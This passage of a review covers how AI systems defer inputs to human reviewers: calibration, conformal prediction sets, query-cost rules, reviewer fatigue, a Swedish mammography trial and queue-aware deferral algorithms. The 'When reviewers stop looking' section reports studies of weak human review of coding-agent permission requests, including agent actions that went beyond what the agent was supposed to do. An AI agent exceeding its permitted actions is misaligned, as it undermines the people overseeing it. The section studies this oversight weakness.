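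Deployed labellers will usually find it harder to learn to read a score than these participants did. The scores in the experiment separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly, and few monitors come close. Participants also had no evidence of their own to weigh against the score. Above all, they got immediate feedback, whereas a labeller's answer normally becomes the official label unchecked. An operator can supply some feedback by mixing in inputs with known answers, as Meta does when it tests its reviewers, and showing labellers how they did. Each retraining may change what the scores mean, so labellers would then need this feedback again.

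### Short lists instead of a single number

A *prediction set* is a short list of possible labels that contains the right one with a stated frequency, such as 90% of the time. *Conformal prediction* constructs such lists using labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each example, the system calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest result as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the list for a new input includes every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.50 for dog, 0.30 for wolf and 0.12 for fox gets the list "dog, wolf". An easier photograph with 0.95 for dog gets a list containing only "dog".

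The length of the list therefore shows how uncertain the model is. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps people. In their main experiment, 450 participants recognised objects, identified emotions in online comments or classified names. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three labels, and some saw conformal sets that contained the right answer about as often as the top three did.

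People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three answers on all three tasks, including emotions (59.1% compared with 55.4%). The conformal sets did not consistently save time. On emotions and names, the model alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help, so the operator would have done better to use the model's answers directly.

The sets helped most when they contained a single label, which happens when the model is confident. Flagged inputs will often have larger sets. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) tested conditions closer to this. Its 600 participants labelled photographs from 1,000 possible classes, and some of the photographs had blur, snow or other distortions that the model had not been prepared for. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the model's top answer, 64% with its top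 ten answers and 66% with prediction sets. The table shows the results for distorted photographs that were hard for the model.

| Average length of the set | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

People were more accurate with sets than with the other displays on these photographs, but when the sets were longest, people did just as well with no help. In both rows, seeing the model's top answer made people less accurate than having no help. The experiment also favoured the sets, because the set contained the right answer for 90% of the photographs the researchers selected, despite the distortion.

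Conformal prediction guarantees the stated frequency only on average over inputs from the same source as the labelled examples, so it may not hold for the flagged ones. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs a day, sets with a 95% target may omit the right answer 500 times. If all 500 omissions were among the 600 flagged inputs, the sets would contain the right answer for only 17% of those inputs. The operator can avoid this by constructing the sets from labelled examples of flagged inputs. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), on labelling cell types, describes a system that constructs sets specifically for the cases it defers to an expert.

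Some researchers go further and require people to choose from the list. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed this and tested it in simulation. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then tested it with 2,751 people and 1,200 distorted images from 16 classes. People were right on 76.0% of the images without help, and the classifier on 84.8%. Over the range of list lengths that worked well, people who had to choose from the list did better than people who could also pick "Other" and give a different label, and who therefore had to judge when the list was wrong.

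A follow-up study found that restricting choices can also help with a series of decisions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a spreading wildfire in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. The system let players choose only among actions that an AI agent rated close to its best one. People using the system scored about 30% higher than people playing without it and over 2% higher than the AI agent alone.

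That agent was much better at the game than unaided people. On flagged inputs, the model is often less accurate than the labeller, and a restricted list also leaves labellers no way to report a novel class. Even with known classes, the restriction can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to limit how often this happens and found a trade-off between limiting it and overall accuracy. Labellers should keep a "none of these" option for flagged inputs.

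Prediction sets can also make label quality more uneven. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), sets improved people's accuracy more on some groups of inputs than on others. Adjusting the sets to contain the right answer equally often in every group widened the gap, because it made them larger for the hard groups and smaller for the easy ones. The researchers recommend making the sets equally large across groups instead.

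A prediction set also doesn't show people how to choose among its labels. "Dog, wolf" could mean 50% and 45%, or 80% and 16%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, contrast this with calibrated probabilities, which a person can in principle use to work out the best decision. It may be better to show a set only for some inputs, and *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies how a system could learn when to show one from records of people's answers.

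### Confidence that fits the labeller's own

People weigh a score against their own confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the odds that people would adopt a conflicting AI answer fell by 42% for each extra point of confidence they had before seeing it. Relying on their own confidence is sensible only if it is justified, and the more confident security analysts who labelled emails gave fewer correct labels.

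*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) argues that a score should be aligned with the person's own confidence as well as calibrated. Suppose the yes-or-no question is whether a photograph contains an animal. The score is *aligned* if, whenever the person and the AI both think "yes" is more likely for one set of photographs than for another, animals are at least as common in the first set. Without alignment, someone who sensibly puts more trust in higher scores may be unable to make the best decisions, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

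Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with a card game played by 703 people. In each round, the computer drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, which was perfectly calibrated, and could change their guess. In the group with the least alignment, the researchers chose the 21 cards to mislead. Participants in this group tended to see extra red cards when the pile had fewer reds than the AI's figure suggested, and extra black cards when it had more.

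When their first guess was not the best one, people in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the cards these groups saw were also less misleading, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the misleading cards and changed only the AI's figures, using data from 302 other players to recalibrate them to account for people's own confidence. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people ended on the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often.

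Alignment may also make a score easier to learn to use. Suppose a labeller has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten. Without alignment, the labeller may have to learn the best decision separately for all 40 combinations. With alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs in the AI's score, one for each level of their own confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez proved a version of this in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026). If *H* and *B* are the numbers of levels for the person and the AI, any learner's regret over *T* decisions can grow in proportion to √(*H* × *B* × *T*). With perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps regret to the order of √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), which does not depend on *B*.

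On data from two earlier experiments with people, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that did not, even when alignment was imperfect. This result is about how fast an algorithm can learn, not how fast people do, and it assumes that the correct answer becomes known after every decision.

To get aligned scores for flagged inputs, an operator would have to ask labellers how confident they are before showing them the score, then count errors separately for each combination of score and confidence. With five score bands, four confidence levels and 200 labels per combination, that takes 4,000 labels, or nearly a week of flags at 600 a day. Those labels would have to come from someone more reliable than the labellers, because the operator cannot use a labeller's own answers to check whether that labeller's confidence was justified.

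## When a query is worth its price

At 30 seconds each, 4,000 labels take more than 33 hours of reviewers' time. Each request also delays the decision and takes attention that the reviewer could give to another input, and the answer may be wrong.

Some inputs contain private or disturbing material. Bondi and colleagues warned participants that the wildlife photographs might show distressing scenes of predators and prey, or people who had walked past a camera. They had removed every photograph that earlier volunteers had labelled as showing a person, but the volunteers may have missed some. Hiding part of an input limits what the labeller sees but can make the labels less accurate. The security analysts in the email study, for example, had to judge messages whose text they could not read.

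### The rule for one input

Let *E* be the cost of an error and *Q* the cost of a query, in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes of staff time. Let *p* be the model's accuracy on inputs like the current one and *a* the authority's accuracy on them. Acting on the model's answer costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average. Asking costs *Q* + (1 − *a*) × *E*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

*a* − *p* > *Q*/*E*

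If an error costs 20 and a query costs 1, *Q*/*E* is 0.05. A system with a perfect authority should ask whenever *p* is below 0.95. If the authority is right 90% of the time, it should ask only when *p* is below 0.85.

In the earlier example of 600 flagged inputs a day, the authority is right on 90% of them and the model on 50%. Asking is therefore worthwhile if an error costs more than 2.5 times as much as a query.

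With a perfect authority, the condition becomes 1 − *p* > *Q*/*E*, which is Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states this rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. With free queries, the condition becomes *a* > *p*, which is Mozannar and Sontag's rule for learning to defer, apart from ties.

The same reasoning works with several authorities. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) allows each expert to have a separate price for errors and for queries, and the system should pick the option with the lowest expected total. Suppose an error costs 20 and the model is right 75% of the time, so acting on its answer costs 5 on average. A junior reviewer who costs 1 and is right 85% of the time brings the total to 4. A senior reviewer who costs 4 and is right 97% of the time brings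 it to 4.6, so the junior reviewer is the better choice. If an error costs 100, the totals are 25 for the model, 16 for the junior reviewer and 7 for the senior one.

Different kinds of error can also have different costs. Suppose that leaving up a forum post that breaks the rules costs 100, removing a harmless post costs 5, and asking a perfect moderator costs 1. Asking then has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability that the post breaks the rules is between 1% and 80%. The system should ask about a post that is 97% likely to be harmless, but should remove a post without asking if it is 85% likely to break the rules. A single confidence threshold cannot do this, so rules like those in *MOBA* (2019) use two.

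All these calculations need accurate values of *p* and *a* for the flagged inputs. In the calibration example, the model's confidence was 90%, but it was right on only half of the flagged inputs. An operator who believed the 90% would see no reason to ask an authority who is also right 90% of the time, although asking would prevent 40 errors per 100 flagged inputs.

### Adding the value of the label for training

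The rule counts only the decision at hand. If the label is also expected to save an amount *V* on later decisions, the system should ask when

(*a* − *p*) × *E* + *V* > *Q*

This can justify a query even when the authority is no more accurate than the model. *V* is close to zero for a smudged character that could be a 3 or an 8, and much higher for one of the first examples of a new class. *V* can be negative if the model will train on the label and the label is likely to be wrong.

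*V* is hard to estimate because labels often have value only in combination. Lukina and colleagues' framework needed about 300 labels before it retrained the network on a new type of handwritten digit, so the first label alone had no effect on the network. It makes more sense to compare the cost and value of the whole batch. Suppose a new class appears 20 times a day, the model gets every example wrong, and retraining on 300 labels lets it classify 80% of them correctly. With *Q* = 1 and *E* = 20, the labels cost 300. After retraining, the model makes 16 fewer errors a day, which saves 320, so the savings exceed the cost of the labels within a day.

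DeSalvo and colleagues cite this difficulty as one reason standard *bandit algorithms*, which learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward, don't suit deferral well. The reward for each query would have to balance its immediate cost against the long-term benefit of the label.

### Setting a cap instead of a price

An operator may not know what an error costs, or may have a fixed number of staff hours. The usual alternative is to cap the number of queries. As *MOBA* explains, this requires the operator to know the costs of different errors but not the cost of a query. If all errors are equally bad, the operator doesn't need to know any costs, and the goal is to make as few errors as possible within the cap. Another option is to set a maximum error rate for the inputs that the model handles alone, then let it handle as many as possible within that limit.

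*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that the best rule under a cap on abstentions (here, queries) is also the best rule for some fixed cost per abstention. The operator can work out that cost from the most confident input that still gets a query. Suppose the authority is perfect, the cap is 480 queries a day, and the model is 70% likely to be right on the 480th least confident input. The cap then implies that a query costs 30% as much as an error. If the true figure is closer to 5%, the operator should hire more reviewers. If the model is instead 98% likely to be right on that input, the implied figure is 2%, and some of the queries cost more than they save.

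This equivalence holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same. When a novel class appears, a system with a fixed price sends more queries, while one with a cap sends the same number and lets more errors through.

Bondi and colleagues used a cap to choose which wildlife photographs to defer. Their models gave each photograph a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal. The system deferred when the score fell between two thresholds, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂. The researchers could find the best pair by trying every combination on a grid:

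maximise accuracy(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), subject to deferral rate(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) ≤ *r*

Here *r* is the cap, and accuracy is that of the whole system, with volunteers' past labels standing in for people's answers on the deferred photographs. The range need not be centred on 0.5, because the thresholds depend on how well people did at each score. The researchers varied the penalty for each deferral, in effect its price, to see how accuracy changed with the number of deferrals. They settled on a deferral rate of 1%.

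In one study, researchers estimated that their system would reduce the photographs people review each month from 109,000 to about 1,000, and the time spent from 302 hours to about 3. The 302 hours assume ten seconds for every photograph. The researchers also estimated that an easy photograph takes only one second, so reviewing everything would take closer to 33 hours. The system would still save about 30 hours a month.

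Nearly all of that saving comes from letting the models handle the easy photographs, where they were right 97.8% of the time. On the photographs they deferred, the models were right 57.7% of the time. Participants who did not see the models' predictions were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the models got right and 50.5% of those that the models got wrong, which gives about 60% for the deferred photographs overall. At that accuracy, the 1,000 queries prevent only about 20 errors, so they are worth making only if an error costs at least about 50 times as much as a query. The participants had only brief training, and experienced volunteers might do better.

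### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

Rare errors lower a monitor's precision just as rare novel inputs did in the earlier example. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a model's errors but also wrongly flags 5% of its correct answers. If the model is wrong on 1% of 10,000 inputs, only 90 of the 585 flags mark real errors, a precision of about 15%. The same monitor would have very different precision at other error rates:

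| Model's error rate | Errors flagged per 10,000 inputs | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

A better model therefore lowers the precision of an unchanged monitor. At a 1% error rate, reducing false flags helps most. Halving them raises precision from 15% to 27%, while catching every error raises it only to 17%.

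Queries can be worth their price even when precision is low. With *Q*/*E* at 0.05, a perfect authority is worth asking as long as more than 5% of flags are real errors. But real authorities also make mistakes on the false flags. One who is right on 90% of all 585 flagged inputs fixes 81 errors and spoils about 50 correct answers. The net gain of about 31 errors is worth the price of 630 queries, just above the 585 made. If the authority's accuracy drops to 89%, the gain is worth only about 513 queries, which is less than they cost.

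Operators can set how much each type of flag interrupts people according to its precision. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues at Uber, 2026) describes a tool that checks annotators' work against the labelling rules as they produce it. On artificial test data, its precision was 1.00 for formatting rules, 0.91 for simple rules such as including a greeting, and 0.40 for subjective rules such as keeping a professional tone. The tool therefore presents flags as suggestions that annotators can ignore, to prevent *alert fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many warnings.

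During a month of real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of flagged errors and dismissed the other 18% as false. The share of flags that were right may be lower than 82%, since annotators may have accepted some just to move on.

### When reviewers stop looking

In the example above, queries were no longer worthwhile once accuracy dropped by one percentage point, and recent measurements suggest that attention can fall much further. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on users of the company's coding agent, which asks permission before it runs commands. Users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But when researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early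 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Even so, participants in the standard human-in-the-loop condition approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do, which makes their review a weak safeguard.

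People's reviewing habits also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, done by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because work was piling up.

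Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The proposed changes weren't getting smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. Better code would also lead to more approvals, and to fewer comments, because reviewers have less to write about code they accept. This weakens the drop in comments as evidence of carelessness.

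Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped checks when they were short of time. An approval may therefore reflect tiredness or habit rather than trust in the agent. A system that treats every approval as a correct label will learn from careless ones and may ask less often about the same kind of action.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for human fatigue in its deferral rule. In its simulations, a person's accuracy rises during a warm-up period, then declines as they handle more deferred cases. Cases the AI handles do not add to the person's fatigue.

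If a reviewer's accuracy falls as the workload grows, the one-input rule leaves out part of the cost of a query. Suppose a reviewer is right on 90% of 600 inputs but would be right on only 88% of 700, and the model is right on 70% of the extra 100. Asking about the extra inputs would prevent 18 errors on them but add 12 on the original 600, for a net reduction of 6. If an error costs 20 and a query costs 1, the extra queries cost 100 and save 120. The one-input rule would put the saving at 360 because it counts only the 18 errors prevented.

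Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. Test inputs with known errors can also show when a reviewer's attention starts to decline. Removing the least useful flags saves time and leaves reviewers more alert for the others.

### Assigning second readings by risk

The best evidence that targeting expert attention can work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to screening with an AI system called Transpara, which gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. About a tenth of examinations received each score. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 in the AI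 group, and two read those scored 10.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious areas on the images, but hid the marks until the radiologist had looked at the unmarked images. The riskiest 1% of examinations had an extra warning, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

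*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
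|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, the same reduction Lång and colleagues had found in an interim analysis of about 80,000 women. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a negative result, was 98.5% in both groups. The small difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance.

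Second readings are a kind of query, and the price rule explains why dropping most of them did little harm. In earlier studies of the same AI system, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, so a second radiologist would have found few cancers among the other nine-tenths of examinations. About seven in ten of the women called back in the AI group did not have cancer, but by the same rule a precision of 30% is acceptable, because a missed cancer is so much worse than an unnecessary test.

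The trial does not show how much routing alone contributed. Fewer second readings explain the lower workload, but they cannot explain why radiologists found more cancers. That gain probably came from the scores and marks. A radiologist still read every woman's images, so the trial supports reducing two readings to one, but not removing the radiologist entirely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial's three reports did not measure deaths from breast cancer or *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

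### Saving queries while training the deferral rule

Before a system can choose between authorities, it has to learn who is right about what. The standard method asks every expert about every training example. With three reviewers and 5,000 examples, that is 15,000 queries, or 125 hours at 30 seconds each. DeSalvo and colleagues reduce this to at most one query per example, in four steps:

1. The algorithm picks one expert at random for each example.
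2. It compares all the deferral rules that still fit the results so far. The more they disagree about sending this example to that expert, the more likely it is to query the expert. If they all agree, it doesn't ask.
3. It gives each answer a weight of 1 divided by the probability of obtaining it, so that rare queries count for more and the overall estimate is not biased.
4. It discards deferral rules that have done clearly worse than the best one.

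For example, if the algorithm picks one of three experts at random and queries that expert with 50% probability, it has a one in six chance of getting any particular expert's answer, so it counts each answer it gets six times.

In tests on ten datasets, this method was about as accurate as the standard one. It used 35% to 40% as many queries on datasets with two classes and less than 30% as many on datasets with more. Much of the reduction comes from the first step, which is to ask at most one expert about each example. The tests had one expert per class, so with two classes this step alone halves the number of queries. Skipping uninformative queries then removes 20% to 30% of the rest. With 26 experts, asking only one per example cuts the total to less than 4%.

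The experts were simulated, and each was always right about its own class and guessed on the others. The method also assumes that the correct label of every training example is known, because the algorithm needs it to check whether an expert was right. It therefore reduces the cost of learning which expert to ask, but not the cost of obtaining the correct labels.

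## Queues: sharing a few reviewers among many flagged inputs

A price or a cap determines how many queries a system sends, but not when the labels arrive. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 600 inputs a day and the reviewer has time to label 480. If the system sends all 600, the queue grows by 120 a day. After 20 days it holds 2,400 inputs, so a new one waits five days for its label, and the wait keeps getting longer.

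A stricter threshold could reduce the average to 480 a day, but the number of flags varies. On a day with 600 flags the queue still grows by 120, and on a day with 360 the reviewer may run out of work an hour early. It would be better to send more inputs when the queue is short and only the most doubtful ones when it is long.

Waiting also slows learning. In the example where retraining on a new class prevents 16 errors a day, labels that arrive five days late lead to 80 extra errors. Every query can therefore delay the labels that the system needs in order to improve.

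### Which posts to send to moderators

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem for social networks. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

In their model, when a post arrives, the system decides whether to keep or remove it for the time being and whether to add it to the review queue. When a reviewer is free, the system chooses which waiting post they review next. The reviewer finds out how harmful the post really is and reverses the initial decision to keep or remove it if that was wrong. As in the earlier examples, the system gets feedback only on the posts that are reviewed.

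Suppose one post arrives every minute and the reviewers need two minutes per post on average. If the system sends nothing to review, all its wrong decisions stand. If it sends everything, the queue grows by about 30 posts an hour. Eventually each post waits longer than its *lifetime*, the period during which people see it, and the review comes too late to matter. A fixed threshold can cause either problem, depending on which posts arrive.

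Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, compares the harm that a review could prevent with the length of the queue. It sends a post to review if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected harm per period if the system's own decision stands, *ℓ* is the post's lifetime, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The factor *β* is 1/√(*K* × *ℓ*ₘₐₓ), where *K* is the number of types and *ℓ*ₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime. With two types and lifetimes of 200 periods, *β* is 1/20. If *r* is 0.4, the left side is 4, so the system sends a post when four or fewer of its type are waiting. If *r* is 0.05, the left side is 0.5, so the system sends a post only when none are waiting.

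The algorithm uses the queue to measure how busy reviewers are and is more selective about sending posts for review when they are busier, so it doesn't need to forecast posts or staffing. When a reviewer is free, it multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the review speed for that type, then picks the oldest post of the type with the largest product.

Regret is measured against an ideal policy that has the same reviewers but whose posts never wait. When there are few types, the average regret per period grows in proportion to √(*K* × *ℓ*ₘₐₓ), where *ℓ*ₘₐₓ is the maximum lifetime of a post. Sending reviewers no posts or every post can lead to regret proportional to *ℓ*ₘₐₓ itself. For a lifetime of 10,000 periods, the square root is 100. Lykouris and Weng also proved that no fixed rule based on the queue length can improve on the square root of the lifetime.

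In a simulation where the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two, BACID's regret stayed close to zero. A policy that knew the staffing and arrival rates in advance, but did not react to the actual queue, did much worse.

BACID requires the value of *r* for every type. Lykouris and Weng showed that learning *r* from reviews can fail if the system uses the highest value that fits the labels so far, which is meant to give more reviews to types with few labels. In their example, text posts are harmful half the time and videos 95% of the time, but text posts stay visible 96 times as long. So many text posts are waiting that the reviewers never get to a video. Without labels for videos, the system keeps them all.

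Their solution is a second queue, with room for one post, which reviewers always check first. A post can enter this queue if the system cannot yet determine whether posts of its type are harmful on average. In a simulation of a similar case, the system with the second queue soon learned to remove the videos, while without it reviewers saw no videos in 100,000 periods. A query budget that goes only to the most valuable reviews of the day can therefore leave a whole class of inputs without labels.

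### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

Saketos and colleagues study a language model that answers questions with a group of experts as backup. The model never changes, and the system uses the experts' labels only to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level.

The confidence signal is agreement among the model's repeated answers. In the experiments, the system takes the most common of 20 answers, and the number of matches, from 0 to 20, is the confidence level. Answers that mean the same thing, such as 1/2 and 0.5, count as matching. Other signals would work too, such as the gap between the two most common answers or the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The system learns the accuracy of each level separately, so the signal doesn't have to be calibrated, and higher levels don't have to be more accurate.

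There are three costs: one for each wrong answer that the system accepts, one for each review, and one for every round that a question spends in the queue. A round is the time in which one new question can arrive. If *E* is the cost of an error and *M*(*b*) the full cost of adding a question to a queue of *b* others, the best policy is to defer when the model's accuracy at that level is below

1 − *M*(*b*)/*E*

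This is the price rule for a single input with a perfect authority, except that the price, *M*(*b*), now depends on the queue. It includes the review and all the extra waiting that the question causes, both for its own answer and for the answers to later questions. Saketos and colleagues proved that *M*(*b*) never falls as the queue gets longer, so the threshold never rises.

Suppose an error costs 20, a review costs 1.5 and each round of waiting costs 0.5. The expert needs two rounds per question on average. The last question of the day cannot delay any others. If the queue is empty, this question waits one more round on average, so *M* is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the threshold is 0.90. If six questions are ahead of it, it waits 13 rounds on average, so *M* is 1.5 + 6.5 = 8 and the threshold is 0.60.

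An answer that is 75% likely to be right has an expected error cost of 5. The system should defer it when the queue is empty and accept it when six questions are waiting. *M* is usually higher earlier in the day, because each question also delays the ones that arrive after it. The algorithm calculates *M* by working backwards from the end of the run.

### Learning how accurate each level is

The system has to learn the model's accuracy at each level from labels it gets only when it defers. If it used the share of labeled answers that were correct so far, it could overestimate the accuracy and never correct the error. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some level, and the first labeled answer happens to be correct. The estimate is now 100%, so the system accepts every later answer at that level and gets no more labels there. If the first labeled answer is wrong, the estimate is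 too low, but the system keeps deferring and the new labels correct it.

Saketos and colleagues' algorithm is called KL-PBD, where PBD stands for "pessimistic Bellman deferral". It assumes the lowest accuracy that is consistent with the labels so far. If a share *p* of the *n* labels at some level showed a correct answer, this is the smallest *q* for which

*n* × kl(*p*, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*

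*T* is the number of rounds in the whole run, and kl(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) measures how far the observed share is from *q*. With no labels, the assumed accuracy is zero.

For a run of 100,000 rounds, the right-hand side is about 14. Even if the first 20 labels at a level all show correct answers, the algorithm assumes an accuracy of only 50%. It needs 28 correct answers in a row before it accepts an answer at that level with a threshold of 0.60, and 133 with a threshold of 0.90. It therefore collects most of its evidence when the experts have time.

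The algorithm also uses the low estimates to calculate *M*. It therefore overestimates how many questions it will defer later, and can overestimate the harm of adding to the queue. This sometimes leads it to accept an answer that the ideal policy would defer. Saketos and colleagues proved that these errors stay small enough for the guarantees below to hold.

The ideal policy in this case knows the accuracy of every level, but not which answers are right, and it has the same queue. For *K* confidence levels:

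- If the accuracy of every level differs from every threshold by at least *γ*, except where the two are exactly equal, regret is at most of the order of *K* log(*T*)/*γ*.
- Without that condition, regret is at most of the order of √(*K* × *T*), apart from logarithmic factors.

Doubling the rounds from 100,000 to 200,000 raises the first bound by about 6% and the second by about 41%, so the average regret per question shrinks in both cases. Levels close to a threshold are hard to classify, but a wrong decision about them adds little regret. Saketos and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

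### Results on mathematics and medical questions

The algorithm was tested on three sets of questions: 8,792 grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), about 9,100 competition-style problems (NuminaMath) and 187,005 multiple-choice questions from medical exams (MedMCQA). Three small language models of the Qwen family answered the questions, and answer keys took the place of experts. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. One question arrived per round, the simulated experts finished a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue held at most eight questions.

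Agreement between answers was a useful confidence signal for mathematics but nearly useless for medicine. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question matched, the largest model was right only 79% of the time.

The table gives that model's average regret after 100,000 questions. One unit of regret equals the loss from one wrong answer. KL-PBD+ is a variant that starts relying on the model after fewer labels.

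| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+ | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| KL-PBD+ without regard to the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |
| Share of correct labels so far | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Agreement taken as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

Ignoring the queue was by far the most harmful mistake on two of the three sets. A system that ignores the queue keeps deferring inputs until the queue is full, and then has to accept the model's next answers, however doubtful. On the third set, GSM8K, the model was right about 95% of the time, so its answers rarely needed review and the queue was almost always empty.

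The loss from ignoring the queue depends on how fast the experts work. In a separate test with 50,000 medical questions, the version that ignored the queue did exactly as well as KL-PBD+ when the experts finished each question before the next one arrived. When they finished a review in 70% of rounds, its regret was 285, compared with 30 for KL-PBD+. When they finished one in only 20% of rounds, its regret was 8,605, compared with 36. An operator whose reviewers are nearly always free therefore has little reason to use a queue-aware rule.

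Results varied widely when the system used the share of correct labels so far. With the smallest model on NuminaMath, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs that differed only by chance. Runs with fewer deferrals had higher regret, as expected if early luck had led the system to stop requesting labels. A developer who tested the system only once could easily see a good run and miss the problem.

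Learning did not always help. On NuminaMath, treating agreement as accuracy did better than KL-PBD, but not KL-PBD+. However, the regret from treating agreement as accuracy grows in proportion to the number of questions, while KL-PBD's regret grows more slowly, so KL-PBD should eventually do better.

A system can have low regret and still give many wrong answers. In a simulation with different costs, the system answered correctly 99.4% of the time when the expert finished a review in every round, and 77.1% of the time when the expert finished one in only a fifth of rounds. The queue averaged less than one question in both cases. The algorithm keeps the queue short by accepting more of the model's mistakes, which may still be the policy with the lowest cost when experts are scarce.

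### When the assumptions fail

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. Real experts make mistakes, so the system would learn how often the model agrees with the expert, not how often it is correct. Suppose that at some confidence level the model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the expert on 90%, with independent errors. They would agree on only 86%, so with a threshold of 0.90 the system would keep deferring to an expert who is less accurate than the model.

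They also assume that the accuracy of each level stays the same. Once the system accepts every answer at a level even when the queue is empty, it stops collecting labels there. If a model update or a new kind of question then lowers the accuracy, the system cannot detect the drop. Random checks of accepted answers, like those in ASAT, would help reveal it.

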